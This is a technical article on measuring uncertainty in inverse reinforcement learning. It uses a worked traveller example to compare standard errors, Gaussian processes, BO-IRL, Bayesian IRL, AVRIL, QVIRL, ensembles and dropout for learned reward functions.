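For a linear reward, ordinary statistics can supply the width. Let $d = r(1) - r(0)$, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ be the probability of choosing the park. If the traveller passes the park on $k$ of $n$ trips, the log-likelihood and its second derivative are

$$L(d) = k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p), \qquad L''(d) = -n\,p(1-p).$$

If the log-likelihood curves sharply at its peak, even a small change in $d$ makes the recordings much less probable, so the data determine $d$ precisely. The approximate standard error is one over the square root of the curvature:

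$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| | 10 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward of a park | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Predicted share of trips past the park | 80% | 80% |
| Standard error of the reward | 0.79 | 0.079 |
| Approximate 95% range for the reward | −0.16 to 2.94 | 1.23 to 1.54 |
| The same range as a share of trips | 46% to 95% | 77% to 82% |

Ten trips are too few to rule out that the traveller is indifferent to parks, but after 1,000 trips indifference is no longer plausible. The formula is only approximate for ten trips, but a range taken directly from the likelihood is similar, at 50 to 96 per cent.

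Behavioural randomness enters the formula as $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single choice, and makes the estimate more precise. Ten trips split five and five give a standard error of 0.63, compared with 1.05 for a split of nine and one.

With several features and deterministic moves, the curvature for $n$ recorded paths is $n$ times the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Statisticians call this the information matrix. Its inverse gives the variance of each weight and shows which weights the data cannot easily separate.

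Econometricians report standard errors of this kind with their softmax models. Rawat and Rust explain that if the reward and dynamics depend smoothly on a set of parameters, the choice probabilities do too, so the usual large-sample theory of maximum likelihood applies. Hotz and Miller's method needs more care because errors in its first step, which estimates the choice probabilities, carry over to the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira developed a version in which first-step errors no longer affect the reward estimates in large samples.

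These standard errors measure the uncertainty from limited data, assuming the model is correct. They don't include errors from a wrong anchor action, a misjudged demonstrator, or the wrong functional form for the reward. An error in the functional form matters most when we predict a new kind of choice.

### The same data with a different curve

Suppose a new route passes two parks. How often would the traveller choose it over the route with none? A linear reward doubles the value of one park to 2.77, which gives a probability of 94 per cent. But the reward

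$$r(x) = 2.77x - 1.39x^2$$

fits the recordings equally well, because it is also 0 for no parks and 1.39 for one. It describes someone who likes one park but finds that a second cancels the benefit. The two-park route then has a reward of 0, and the traveller chooses it half the time.

Other forms of the reward give different answers, but all the rewards in the table predict that the traveller will choose one park over none on 80 per cent of trips.

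| Form of the reward | Reward of two parks minus none | Probability of choosing two parks over none |
|---|---|---|
| $2.77x - 1.39x^2$ | 0 | 50% |
| Tree that only separates routes with and without a park | 1.39 | 80% |
| Gaussian process, average reward | 1.5 | 82% |
| Network with one S-shaped (tanh) unit, input weight 1 | 1.75 | 85% |
| Linear | 2.77 | 94% |
| $0.69x + 0.69x^2$, the quadratic with the smallest coefficients | 4.16 | 98% |

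After ten trips, the linear model's 95 per cent range for this new choice is 42 to 99.7 per cent, which happens to include every prediction in the table. After 1,000 trips, the range shrinks to between 92 and 96 per cent and includes only the linear model's own prediction. None of those trips offered a route with two parks, so the extra recordings narrow the range without testing the assumption behind the model. We would learn more about this choice from ten trips with a two-park option than from another thousand without one.

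If we leave both coefficients of the quadratic free, as in $r = ax + bx^2$, the curvature does reveal the problem. The recordings fix only the sum $a + b$, and the information matrix is

$$n\,p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged but changes the reward of two parks, so the standard error of that reward is infinite. With only two coefficients, we can see from the matrix which combination the data do not determine.

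### Why curvature fails for a neural network

A network also has flat directions, but many of them are harmless. Take the smallest possible network,

$$r(x) = v\max(0, wx),$$

where $v$ and $w$ are positive. The recordings fix only the product $vw$, at 1.39. The weights $v = 1$ and $w = 1.39$ give exactly the same reward for every route as $v = 2$ and $w = 0.69$. The information matrix is singular, although every such pair predicts 94 per cent for two parks.

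Now add a second hidden unit with output weight $u$:

$$r(x) = v\max(0, wx) + u\max(0, 2x - 3).$$

The new unit is 0 for routes with zero or one park and 1 for routes with two. The likelihood is therefore flat in $u$ as well. But this time the reward of two parks is $2.77 + u$, so setting $u$ to −2.77 lowers the prediction from 94 to 50 per cent.

Both kinds of flat direction make the information matrix singular. In a larger network with units of this type, one can scale any hidden unit's input weights up and its output weight down without changing the reward. A singular matrix is therefore normal for such a network, whether or not the data determine the reward well. The matrix would also be very large, with about 21 billion entries for the 144,000 parameters in the neural part of the Google Maps reward.

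The harmless directions drop out if we calculate the standard error of a prediction instead of the standard errors of the weights. For the two-park route, however, the flat direction in $u$ still makes the error infinite. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}u^2$ makes it finite by adding $\lambda$ to the curvature, so that $u$ contributes a standard error of $1/\sqrt\lambda$. That is 1 if $\lambda = 1$ and 10 if $\lambda = 0.01$. The designer's penalty, which acts as a prior, therefore determines this part of the error, and the recordings don't affect it.

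Without a penalty, training never changes $u$, because the gradient with respect to $u$ is zero on every recorded trip. A network that starts with $u = 0.5$ predicts 96 per cent for the two-park route, and one that starts with $u = -3$ predicts 44 per cent. With a penalty, $u$ shrinks towards zero and the prediction approaches 94 per cent. The architecture also affects the prediction, which is 85 per cent for the tanh network. In each case, the prediction for two parks depends on the designer's choice or a random starting value, as well as on the traveller's behaviour.

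A nonlinear reward can also have several separate best fits, each with its own curvature. Suppose the traveller has an ideal number of parks, $c$, and the reward is

$$r(x) = 3e^{-(x-c)^2}.$$

Two values of $c$ reproduce the 80/20 split exactly, while the values between them fit worse. The table gives the standard errors after 1,000 trips.

| Ideal number of parks | Standard error | Probability of choosing two parks over none | 95% range |
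|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.02 | 32% | 28% to 36% |
| 1.84 | 0.04 | 94% | 94% to 95% |

The two ranges are narrow and far apart. If an optimiser stopped at the first solution, the fitted reward would imply that the traveller usually avoids the two-park route. The standard error would be small, and nothing in the output would show that a second solution exists. This reward has only one parameter, so the cause is not a flat direction.

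Rawat and Rust describe a related difficulty in econometrics, where researchers use networks to approximate the Q-values but keep a simple reward. To get standard errors for the reward parameters, they need to know how the fitted Q-values respond to a small change in the reward. Calculating this directly requires a matrix of second derivatives for all the network's weights, which is usually infeasible to compute. Refitting with a slightly different reward is unreliable because the network may reach a different optimum. Rawat and Rust cite a recent method by Nguyen that calculates the response quickly and accurately. The reward in that setting still has a few meaningful parameters, such as the cost of replacing an engine. When the reward is itself a network, a standard error for one of its weights would be of little interest even if we could compute it.

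### A Gaussian process with its variance left out

GPIRL starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, but it sets the Gaussian process's variance to zero before computing the policy. For the traveller, suppose the inducing points are at zero and one park and the kernel's settings $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ are both 1. After 1,000 trips, the average reward of the two-park route is 1.5 higher than that of the route with no park, so the predicted probability of taking the two-park route is 82 per cent. The Gaussian process also gives the two-park reward a standard deviation of 0.74, which would turn the prediction into a range of roughly 52 to 95 per cent, but GPIRL reports only the 82 per cent.

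Leaving out the variance avoids a difficult calculation. Each reward function has its own softmax policy, so averaging the likelihood over all the functions that the Gaussian process allows would require repeatedly solving for a new policy.

The mean reward function is often enough for planning. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards at each state, so its average over the possible reward functions equals its total under the mean reward function. Planning with the mean therefore loses nothing when the goal is only the highest average total, but avoiding a route that might turn out badly also requires the variance.

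Restoring the variance would show only part of the missing uncertainty. GPIRL treats the fitted rewards at the inducing points as exact, so the variance there is zero whether the model is fitted to 10 trips or 1,000. It also treats the fitted kernel settings as exact, although they affect the extrapolation. Changing $\Lambda$ from 1 to 4 lowers the prediction for two parks from 82 to 69 per cent.

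### Searching for other rewards that fit

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) argues that an IRL method should describe the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of returning one. Its method, BO-IRL, tries one set of reward parameters at a time, solves for the policy and calculates the likelihood of the demonstrations. It uses the results so far to choose the most promising parameters to try next.

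To make that choice, BO-IRL fits a Gaussian process to the likelihoods it has found. Unlike the one in GPIRL, this Gaussian process describes how the likelihood varies with the reward parameters. Its variance is high where the search has tried few parameters. With enough computing time, the variance would shrink to almost nothing, even if many different rewards fitted equally well.

An ordinary kernel works badly for this search because it assumes that rewards with similar parameters have similar likelihoods. Rewards with very different parameters can imply the same behaviour, for example through shaping. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards by their effect on paths. For a recorded path $\tau$, they generate several random paths $\tau'$ with the same start and length, and calculate

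$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')}}.$$

The partition function cancels, so there is no need to compute it. Repeating this for several recorded paths gives a list of numbers for each reward. Shaped versions of a reward have nearly the same list if the paths are long, so the search doesn't have to explore each version separately.

They tested the method on four tasks, all with very few unknowns.

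| Task | Parameters to learn |
|---|---|
| Collecting coins on a grid of 36 cells | Three, which set an S-shaped function of the number of coins |
| Driving in Börlange, a Swedish town (20,199 states) | Three weights, for travel time, turns and the number of road links |
| Moving a ball through a maze | Two coordinates of the target |
| Fetch-Reach, moving a simulated robot's gripper to a target | A distance threshold and a penalty for being outside it |

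BO-IRL found more than one region of high likelihood in every task. In Fetch-Reach, the regions were clearly separate. On the Börlange roads, where the demonstrator was simulated and had a linear reward, the good fits formed long bands. Many combinations of weights fitted well as long as the balance between travel time and left turns was right.

On the grid and the roads, some rewards fitted the demonstrations better than the true reward did, which is normal with a finite sample. If the traveller's true probability of choosing the park is 70 per cent but the traveller chooses it on 8 trips out of 10, those trips are about 1.3 times as probable under the fitted reward, which gives 80 per cent, as under the true one. The best-fitting reward therefore need not be the true one, even when the search has worked correctly.

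The maps of these regions do not show how probable each reward is. Balakrishnan and colleagues marked rewards whose negative log-likelihood was at most 1 or 10 per cent higher than the true reward's. If the true reward's value is 500, a 1 per cent increase adds 5, which makes the demonstrations about 150 times less probable. A marked reward can therefore still explain the demonstrations poorly.

Choosing a reward by its fit alone can produce a worse policy, as happened in Fetch-Reach. The reward there is 0 when the gripper is within a threshold distance of the target and a penalty otherwise. After 11 rounds, the best reward so far had a small threshold, so the gripper had to come close to the target. By round 90, the search had found a reward with a higher likelihood but a large threshold, which let the gripper stop well short. The policies trained on the later rewards succeeded less often.

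The maze gave a similar result. By the fourth round, the search had found a target close to the true one. Between rounds 9 and 20, it replaced this target with others that fitted better but were farther from the true one, and the better fit did not reliably lead to a better policy.

Some of these improvements in fit may be noise, because in both tasks the policy for each reward came from a reinforcement learning algorithm whose results vary from run to run. For Fetch-Reach, the likelihood was an average over three runs. Even so, a method that returned only the best-fitting reward would have discarded the more useful one without recording it.

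BO-IRL did not search over neural-network rewards. In the maze, the researchers replaced an earlier study's neural network with a reward that had two parameters, the coordinates of the target. They also tried Wulfmeier and colleagues' deep MaxEnt method, but it never matched the demonstrator on the grid, and the road network was too large for it. The experiments show that separate good fits can occur with as few as two parameters. A neural network with thousands of weights has more room for such fits, but mapping them would require a search in thousands of dimensions, and the researchers left extending BO-IRL even to moderately larger problems for future work.

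### What "cannot" means

A single fitted reward cannot show how uncertain the estimate is, because $r_\theta(s,a)$ returns only a number and data sets of very different sizes can lead to the same $\theta$. This is also true of linear rewards, but their uncertainty can usually be estimated simply from the curvature of the likelihood. In both cases, the recordings contain information about the uncertainty. The traveller's 10 trips and 1,000 trips produce likelihoods with the same peak but different widths, and fitting keeps only the peak.

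Adding a second output to the network does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose the network also returned a temperature $\sigma$, so that choices followed a softmax of $r/\sigma$. Maximum likelihood would adjust $\sigma$ to match how erratic the traveller's choices are. The fit depends only on the ratio $r/\sigma$, whose best value is 1.39 after both 10 trips and 1,000. The second output would therefore be another estimate of how random the traveller's behaviour is.

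To represent reward uncertainty, a method has to keep more than one possible $\theta$, for instance as a posterior over the weights or as a set of separately trained networks. Neither approach requires a change to how the network computes a reward. Both still need an assumption about what rewards are where there are no data, because the value of a second park can't be inferred from trips that never passed one.

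## How well do posteriors and ensembles supply the missing uncertainty?

A posterior represents the uncertainty that a single reward estimate leaves out, but computing it exactly is feasible only for small problems. Most methods therefore approximate it, and some of the approximations greatly understate the uncertainty.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Bayes' theorem to combine a prior over rewards with the demonstrator's actions:

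$$P(R\mid\mathcal D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

The product is the likelihood of the action-based model, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. The prior $P(R)$ can be uniform or favour rewards close to zero. For problems with a few goals, one suggested prior gives most states a reward near the lowest or highest possible value.

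Suppose $\alpha = 1$ for the traveller who passes the park on 80 per cent of trips, and the rewards of routes with no park, one park and two parks have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | 10 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward of one park minus none | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 95% range for that difference | −0.1 to 2.6 | 1.23 to 1.54 |
| Probability that the traveller prefers no park to one | 3.5% | practically 0 |
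| 95% range for how often the traveller would choose two parks over none | 13% to 96% | 15% to 96% |

More trips narrow the range for the familiar choice but hardly change the range for the new one. The linear model's standard error gave a range of only 92 to 96 per cent for the same two-park choice after 1,000 trips.

For larger problems, Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

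1. Start from a random reward on a grid of possible rewards and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on the grid and check whether the current policy is still optimal. If not, update the policy.
3. Move to the new reward with probability 1 if it is more probable than the old one, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the two. Return to step 2.

The share of time the algorithm spends at each reward approximates that reward's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of these probabilities, so it doesn't need the constant that makes them sum to 1. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps it needs grows with the square of the number of states. But the proof requires rewards so small that the recordings can't strongly favour one reward over another.

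Step 2 is the main obstacle. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out that each new reward needs its own Q-values, which can take hours of training in a complicated environment. They also note that earlier Bayesian methods usually assume a linear reward and a finite number of states. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) say that one sample for an Atari video game would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, drawing 100,000 samples one after another would take over a century.

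### Earlier methods as posterior modes

Finding only the posterior's peak, or mode, is much cheaper. Taking logarithms turns the posterior into a sum:

$$\log P(R\mid\mathcal D) = \log P(\mathcal D\mid R) + \log P(R) + \text{constant}.$$

Many point-estimate methods already maximise a sum like the log posterior, with one term for fit and another that penalises some rewards. The logarithm of a Laplacian prior is, up to an additive constant, proportional to $-\sum_s |R(s)|$, which is the penalty in Ng and Russell's first linear program. Ramachandran and Amir state that this program returns the posterior mode under such a prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

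Choi and Kim extended the result in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) by letting the likelihood be $e^{\beta f}$, where $f$ is any score of how well a reward fits the demonstrations.

| Method | Score $f$ | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's path-based algorithm | Demonstrator's value minus the optimal value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning without its loss term | The same, or a squared version | Gaussian |
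| MaxEnt IRL | Log-probability of the recorded paths | Uniform |

Knowing the prior isn't enough to measure uncertainty with these methods. Under a uniform prior, every positive $\beta$ gives the same mode, but the posterior's width depends on $\beta$. MaxEnt IRL fixes $\beta$ at 1 because its score is the logarithm of an actual probability. The margin methods don't fix $\beta$, so anyone who wanted the width of their posterior would have to choose a value.

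Researchers also disagree about which single reward to take from a posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, since a single peak poorly represents a posterior that has several. They proved that the best policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss. Choi and Kim prefer the mode. In their example with five states in a row, the mode reproduces the demonstrator's policy, while the mean makes an action optimal that the demonstrator didn't take, even though the prior is centred on the true reward.

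In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, the mode led to a better policy than the sampled mean in seven of eight comparisons with the same prior and likelihood. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the exact mean and an average over all the rewards in the posterior. The sampler may not have converged, and Choi and Kim report no sampling results for their largest problems, which had 576 and 1,024 reward weights.

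### AVRIL and the single Q-function

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, replaces sampling with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. One network gives the reward of each state and action a normal distribution $q$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A second network computes Q-values. Training maximises

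$$\sum_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p) + \lambda\log q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The first term fits the recorded actions, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior $p$. The third links the two networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under $q$. Both networks train simultaneously from recordings alone, with no inner loop.

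The third term also shrinks the variance. There is only one Q-function, so it implies only one reward for each recorded transition, and a normal distribution gives a single value the highest density by being narrow. Suppose the prior has variance 1 and $\mu$ already equals the implied reward. The parts of the objective that involve $\sigma^2$ are then

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2 - \tfrac12\sigma^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log\sigma^2,$$

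which is largest at $\sigma^2 = 1-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the variance collapses to zero.

This result doesn't depend on the number of recordings, because recording the same mix of trips 100 times multiplies all three terms by 100 and leaves the best networks unchanged. AVRIL's variance can therefore distinguish places the demonstrator visited from places they didn't, as it roughly did in Chan and van der Schaar's grid example, but it can't distinguish 10 trips from 1,000.

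In *Q-Based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) saw the collapse on a nine-cell grid, using a version of AVRIL that knows the dynamics. The correct standard deviations were between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With $\lambda = 0.2$, five of the nine standard deviations fell below 0.2, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, eight fell below 0.001. The reward depended only on the state, and each state had five actions. If the prior term counts once per state and the tying term once per action, the variance is proportional to $1-5\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.2$.

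AVRIL still imitates well in some settings. On intensive-care records, it predicted decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the imitation methods Chan and van der Schaar compared it with. But that test measures the policy and gives no evidence about the width of the reward distribution.

### QVIRL puts the distribution on the Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL, gives the optimal Q-values a joint normal distribution and derives the rewards from it:

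$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

A standard approximation replaces the maximum of several normal variables, which isn't itself normal, with a normal variable that has nearly the same mean and variance. The reward is then normally distributed too, and its variance comes from the uncertainty in the Q-values. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions minus the divergence between this reward distribution and the prior.

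The likelihood averages the softmax over all the Q-values that remain plausible, again by an approximate formula. For two actions with $\beta = 1$, where $\beta$ plays the role of $\alpha$, it gives

$$P(a_1) \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-m/\sqrt{1+3v/\pi^2}\big)},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the difference between the Q-values. If $m = 4$ and there is no uncertainty, the first action has a probability of 98 per cent. With a standard deviation of 4, the probability falls to 84 per cent. A prediction therefore becomes less extreme when the Q-values are uncertain, even if the best guess stays the same.

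To test the posterior, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 64 cells, each with five demonstrations of five steps. Their reference was ValueWalk, a slow sampler that draws from the true posterior. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the $\lambda$ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% range | Log density of the true reward | Distance from the sampler's posterior | Return of the policy for the mean reward (random = 0, optimal = 100) |
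|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 0.49 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 1.70 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's ranges are about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's miss the true reward nearly half the time. But coverage alone is a weak test here. The researchers drew the true rewards from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also score 90 per cent. Its log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's, because twenty-five recorded steps give little information about most of the 64 cells. The other two columns are better evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations.

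A posterior also lets a planner avoid risk. In a smaller grid, one cell on a short cut had an unknown reward. The best policy for the mean reward took the short cut, while a policy that used the mean minus two standard deviations went around. The benefit was smaller on the 100 grids. Planning for the worst 10 per cent of rewards in QVIRL's posterior raised the return in those cases from 49.0 to 49.7, as measured by the sampler, but lowered the average return from 106.4 to 89.6. With ValueWalk's posterior, the same change raised the return in the worst cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average return much less. QVIRL's normal distributions seem to describe the extremes less well than the centre.

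A posterior can also help decide which demonstration to ask for next. On the grids, requests based on QVIRL's posterior were almost as informative as those based on ValueWalk's, whereas AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

### Equal returns and unequal likelihoods

Bajgar and colleagues also compared QVIRL with the point-estimate method IQ-Learn and with an ensemble version of it, to see whether training several networks would help as much as a posterior. On Lunar Lander and a motorway simulation, QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the baselines and varied less from run to run. With enough data, 15 recorded paths on Lunar Lander and 3 on the motorway, all the methods reached the expert's level.

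On two Atari games, each method learned from 20 demonstrations given as raw screen images. The likelihood columns show the log-probability of the expert's actions in recordings held back from training.

| Method | Pong, return | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, return | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
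| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

IQ-Learn and QVIRL play about equally well, so the returns give no reason to prefer the posterior. The likelihoods differ because IQ-Learn's single set of Q-values gives some of the expert's actions almost no probability. QVIRL is less overconfident, but that doesn't mean it predicts well. If the scores are averages per action, guessing evenly among Pong's usual six actions would score −1.79, better than every method in the table. The table has no row for the IQ-Learn ensemble, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap an ensemble would close.

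### Ensembles and bootstrapping

An ensemble is a set of several reward networks trained separately, and the spread of their outputs is the measure of uncertainty. This approach needs no new theory and works with any of the neural methods. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models trained on human preferences, such as those used to train language models.

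The spread of an ensemble's estimates depends on what differs between its members. Suppose we fit the traveller's linear reward five times to the same ten trips, from different starting values. The log-likelihood has one peak, so all five fits return 1.39 and the spread is zero. It would also be zero with 1,000 trips. Bootstrapping draws a new set of trips, with replacement, for each member. The estimates then vary by about 0.08 with 1,000 trips and much more with ten, in line with the standard errors. With ten trips, though, about one new set in nine contains only trips past the park and has no finite best estimate. No resampled set contains a two-park route, so every linear member still values two parks at twice one park.

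*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random starting values were enough to make neural networks learn a diverse set of rewards. This diversity is useful where the recordings do not determine the reward, but the amount of diversity depends on how the designer initialises and trains the networks.

In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of 16 deep MaxEnt IRL networks on about an hour of off-road driving. Each network turned laser measurements into a map of driving costs. The networks assigned different costs to tall grass and slopes, while an ensemble of linear costs barely varied, as expected from a linear likelihood with a single peak.

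They then drove a full-sized all-terrain vehicle around a 1.6-kilometre course, setting the cost of each place to the average of all the estimates, of the highest ones, or of the lowest ones. With the highest estimates the vehicle went around patches of grass, and with the lowest it drove through taller ones. The safety driver intervened three times with the overall average, four times with each of the other two settings, and seven times with a hand-designed map that only avoided tall objects. The researchers could use the disagreement between estimates to adjust the vehicle's caution, but more caution did not reduce interventions in this small test. They also could not check whether the spread of estimates was accurate, because tall grass has no true cost to compare it with.

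Averaging an ensemble's outputs discards the disagreement between its members, which is the information about uncertainty. For its simulated robots, the original version of T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), trained five networks on different pairs of ranked paths but gave the learner only the average of their outputs.

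### A comparison on Atari, including dropout

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) proposed leaving it on afterwards, so that repeated runs of one network give a range of outputs. This takes much less computation than training several networks.

Brown and colleagues compared a sampled posterior with dropout and with an ensemble, all learned from 12 ranked demonstrations of each of five Atari games. Their posterior method, Bayesian REX, uses the T-REX likelihood, which needs no policy. It trains a network, freezes everything except the last layer, and samples that layer's weights. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The ensemble had five networks, each with its own starting values and subsample of the data.

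Each method produced a lower limit that a policy's total reward should exceed with 95 per cent probability. A useful limit should be higher for a well-trained policy than for a poorly trained one. It should also be low for a policy that does nothing. Such a policy scores zero, but in some games it can survive for a very long time and collect a small learned reward at every step. The table shows how often each method's limits were in the right order.

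| Method | Well-trained policy above poorly trained policy | Doing nothing below poorly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 5 of 5 games | 3 of 5 games |
| Ensemble of five networks | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

None of the methods is reliable on both counts. The ensemble assigned high uncertainty to everything unlike the demonstrations, including better play. Its range also included variation from one game to the next, which may have made it too wide. Dropout failed to flag the do-nothing policy in three games. Brown and colleagues cite Osband's explanation that dropout's spread doesn't shrink towards zero as data accumulate, so it doesn't necessarily measure what the data leave unknown.

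Even the sampled posterior was badly wrong on Seaquest. Its lower limit was 842.5 for the do-nothing policy and 25.3 for the well-trained policy. The samples differed only in the last layer, so they all shared the same learned features. Adding one ranked recording of the do-nothing policy reduced that policy's lower limit to −578.2.

### What the prior and the noise model decide

An exact posterior still depends on its assumptions. If we widen the prior in the traveller example from a standard deviation of 1 to 10, the estimate for one park after 1,000 trips hardly changes. But the range for how often the traveller would choose two parks widens from 15–96 per cent to practically 0–100 per cent. Similarly, when rewards differ only by potential shaping, only the prior can make one more probable than another, however many recordings there are.

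The noise model affects the estimates even for well-recorded choices. With $\alpha = 2$ instead of 1, the 95 per cent range for the value of a park after 1,000 trips is 0.62 to 0.77, entirely below the earlier range of 1.23 to 1.54. Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of $\alpha$ and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's reliability did less harm than overestimating it.

A false belief is worse, because the likelihood assumes that beliefs are correct. As recordings accumulate, the posterior increasingly concentrates on the conclusion that the commuter who underestimates jams by half is indifferent to tolls.

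### The case for a single estimate

Training an ensemble of 16 copies of Google's worldwide route model would take about 22 years on one graphics processor, and each route request would need 16 sets of costs or a rule for combining them. Computation is not a strong objection for smaller problems. QVIRL trained in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for every task except the Atari games. On a graphics processor, Pong took about 90 minutes and Space Invaders about seven hours.

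The stronger argument is that many applications don't use the extra information. Planning for the highest average reward needs only the posterior mean, and with plentiful data the posterior for familiar choices is so narrow that its mean and mode nearly coincide. The equal returns fit this pattern on Lunar Lander, the motorway and Pong, where the researchers tested the policies in the environment the demonstrations came from.
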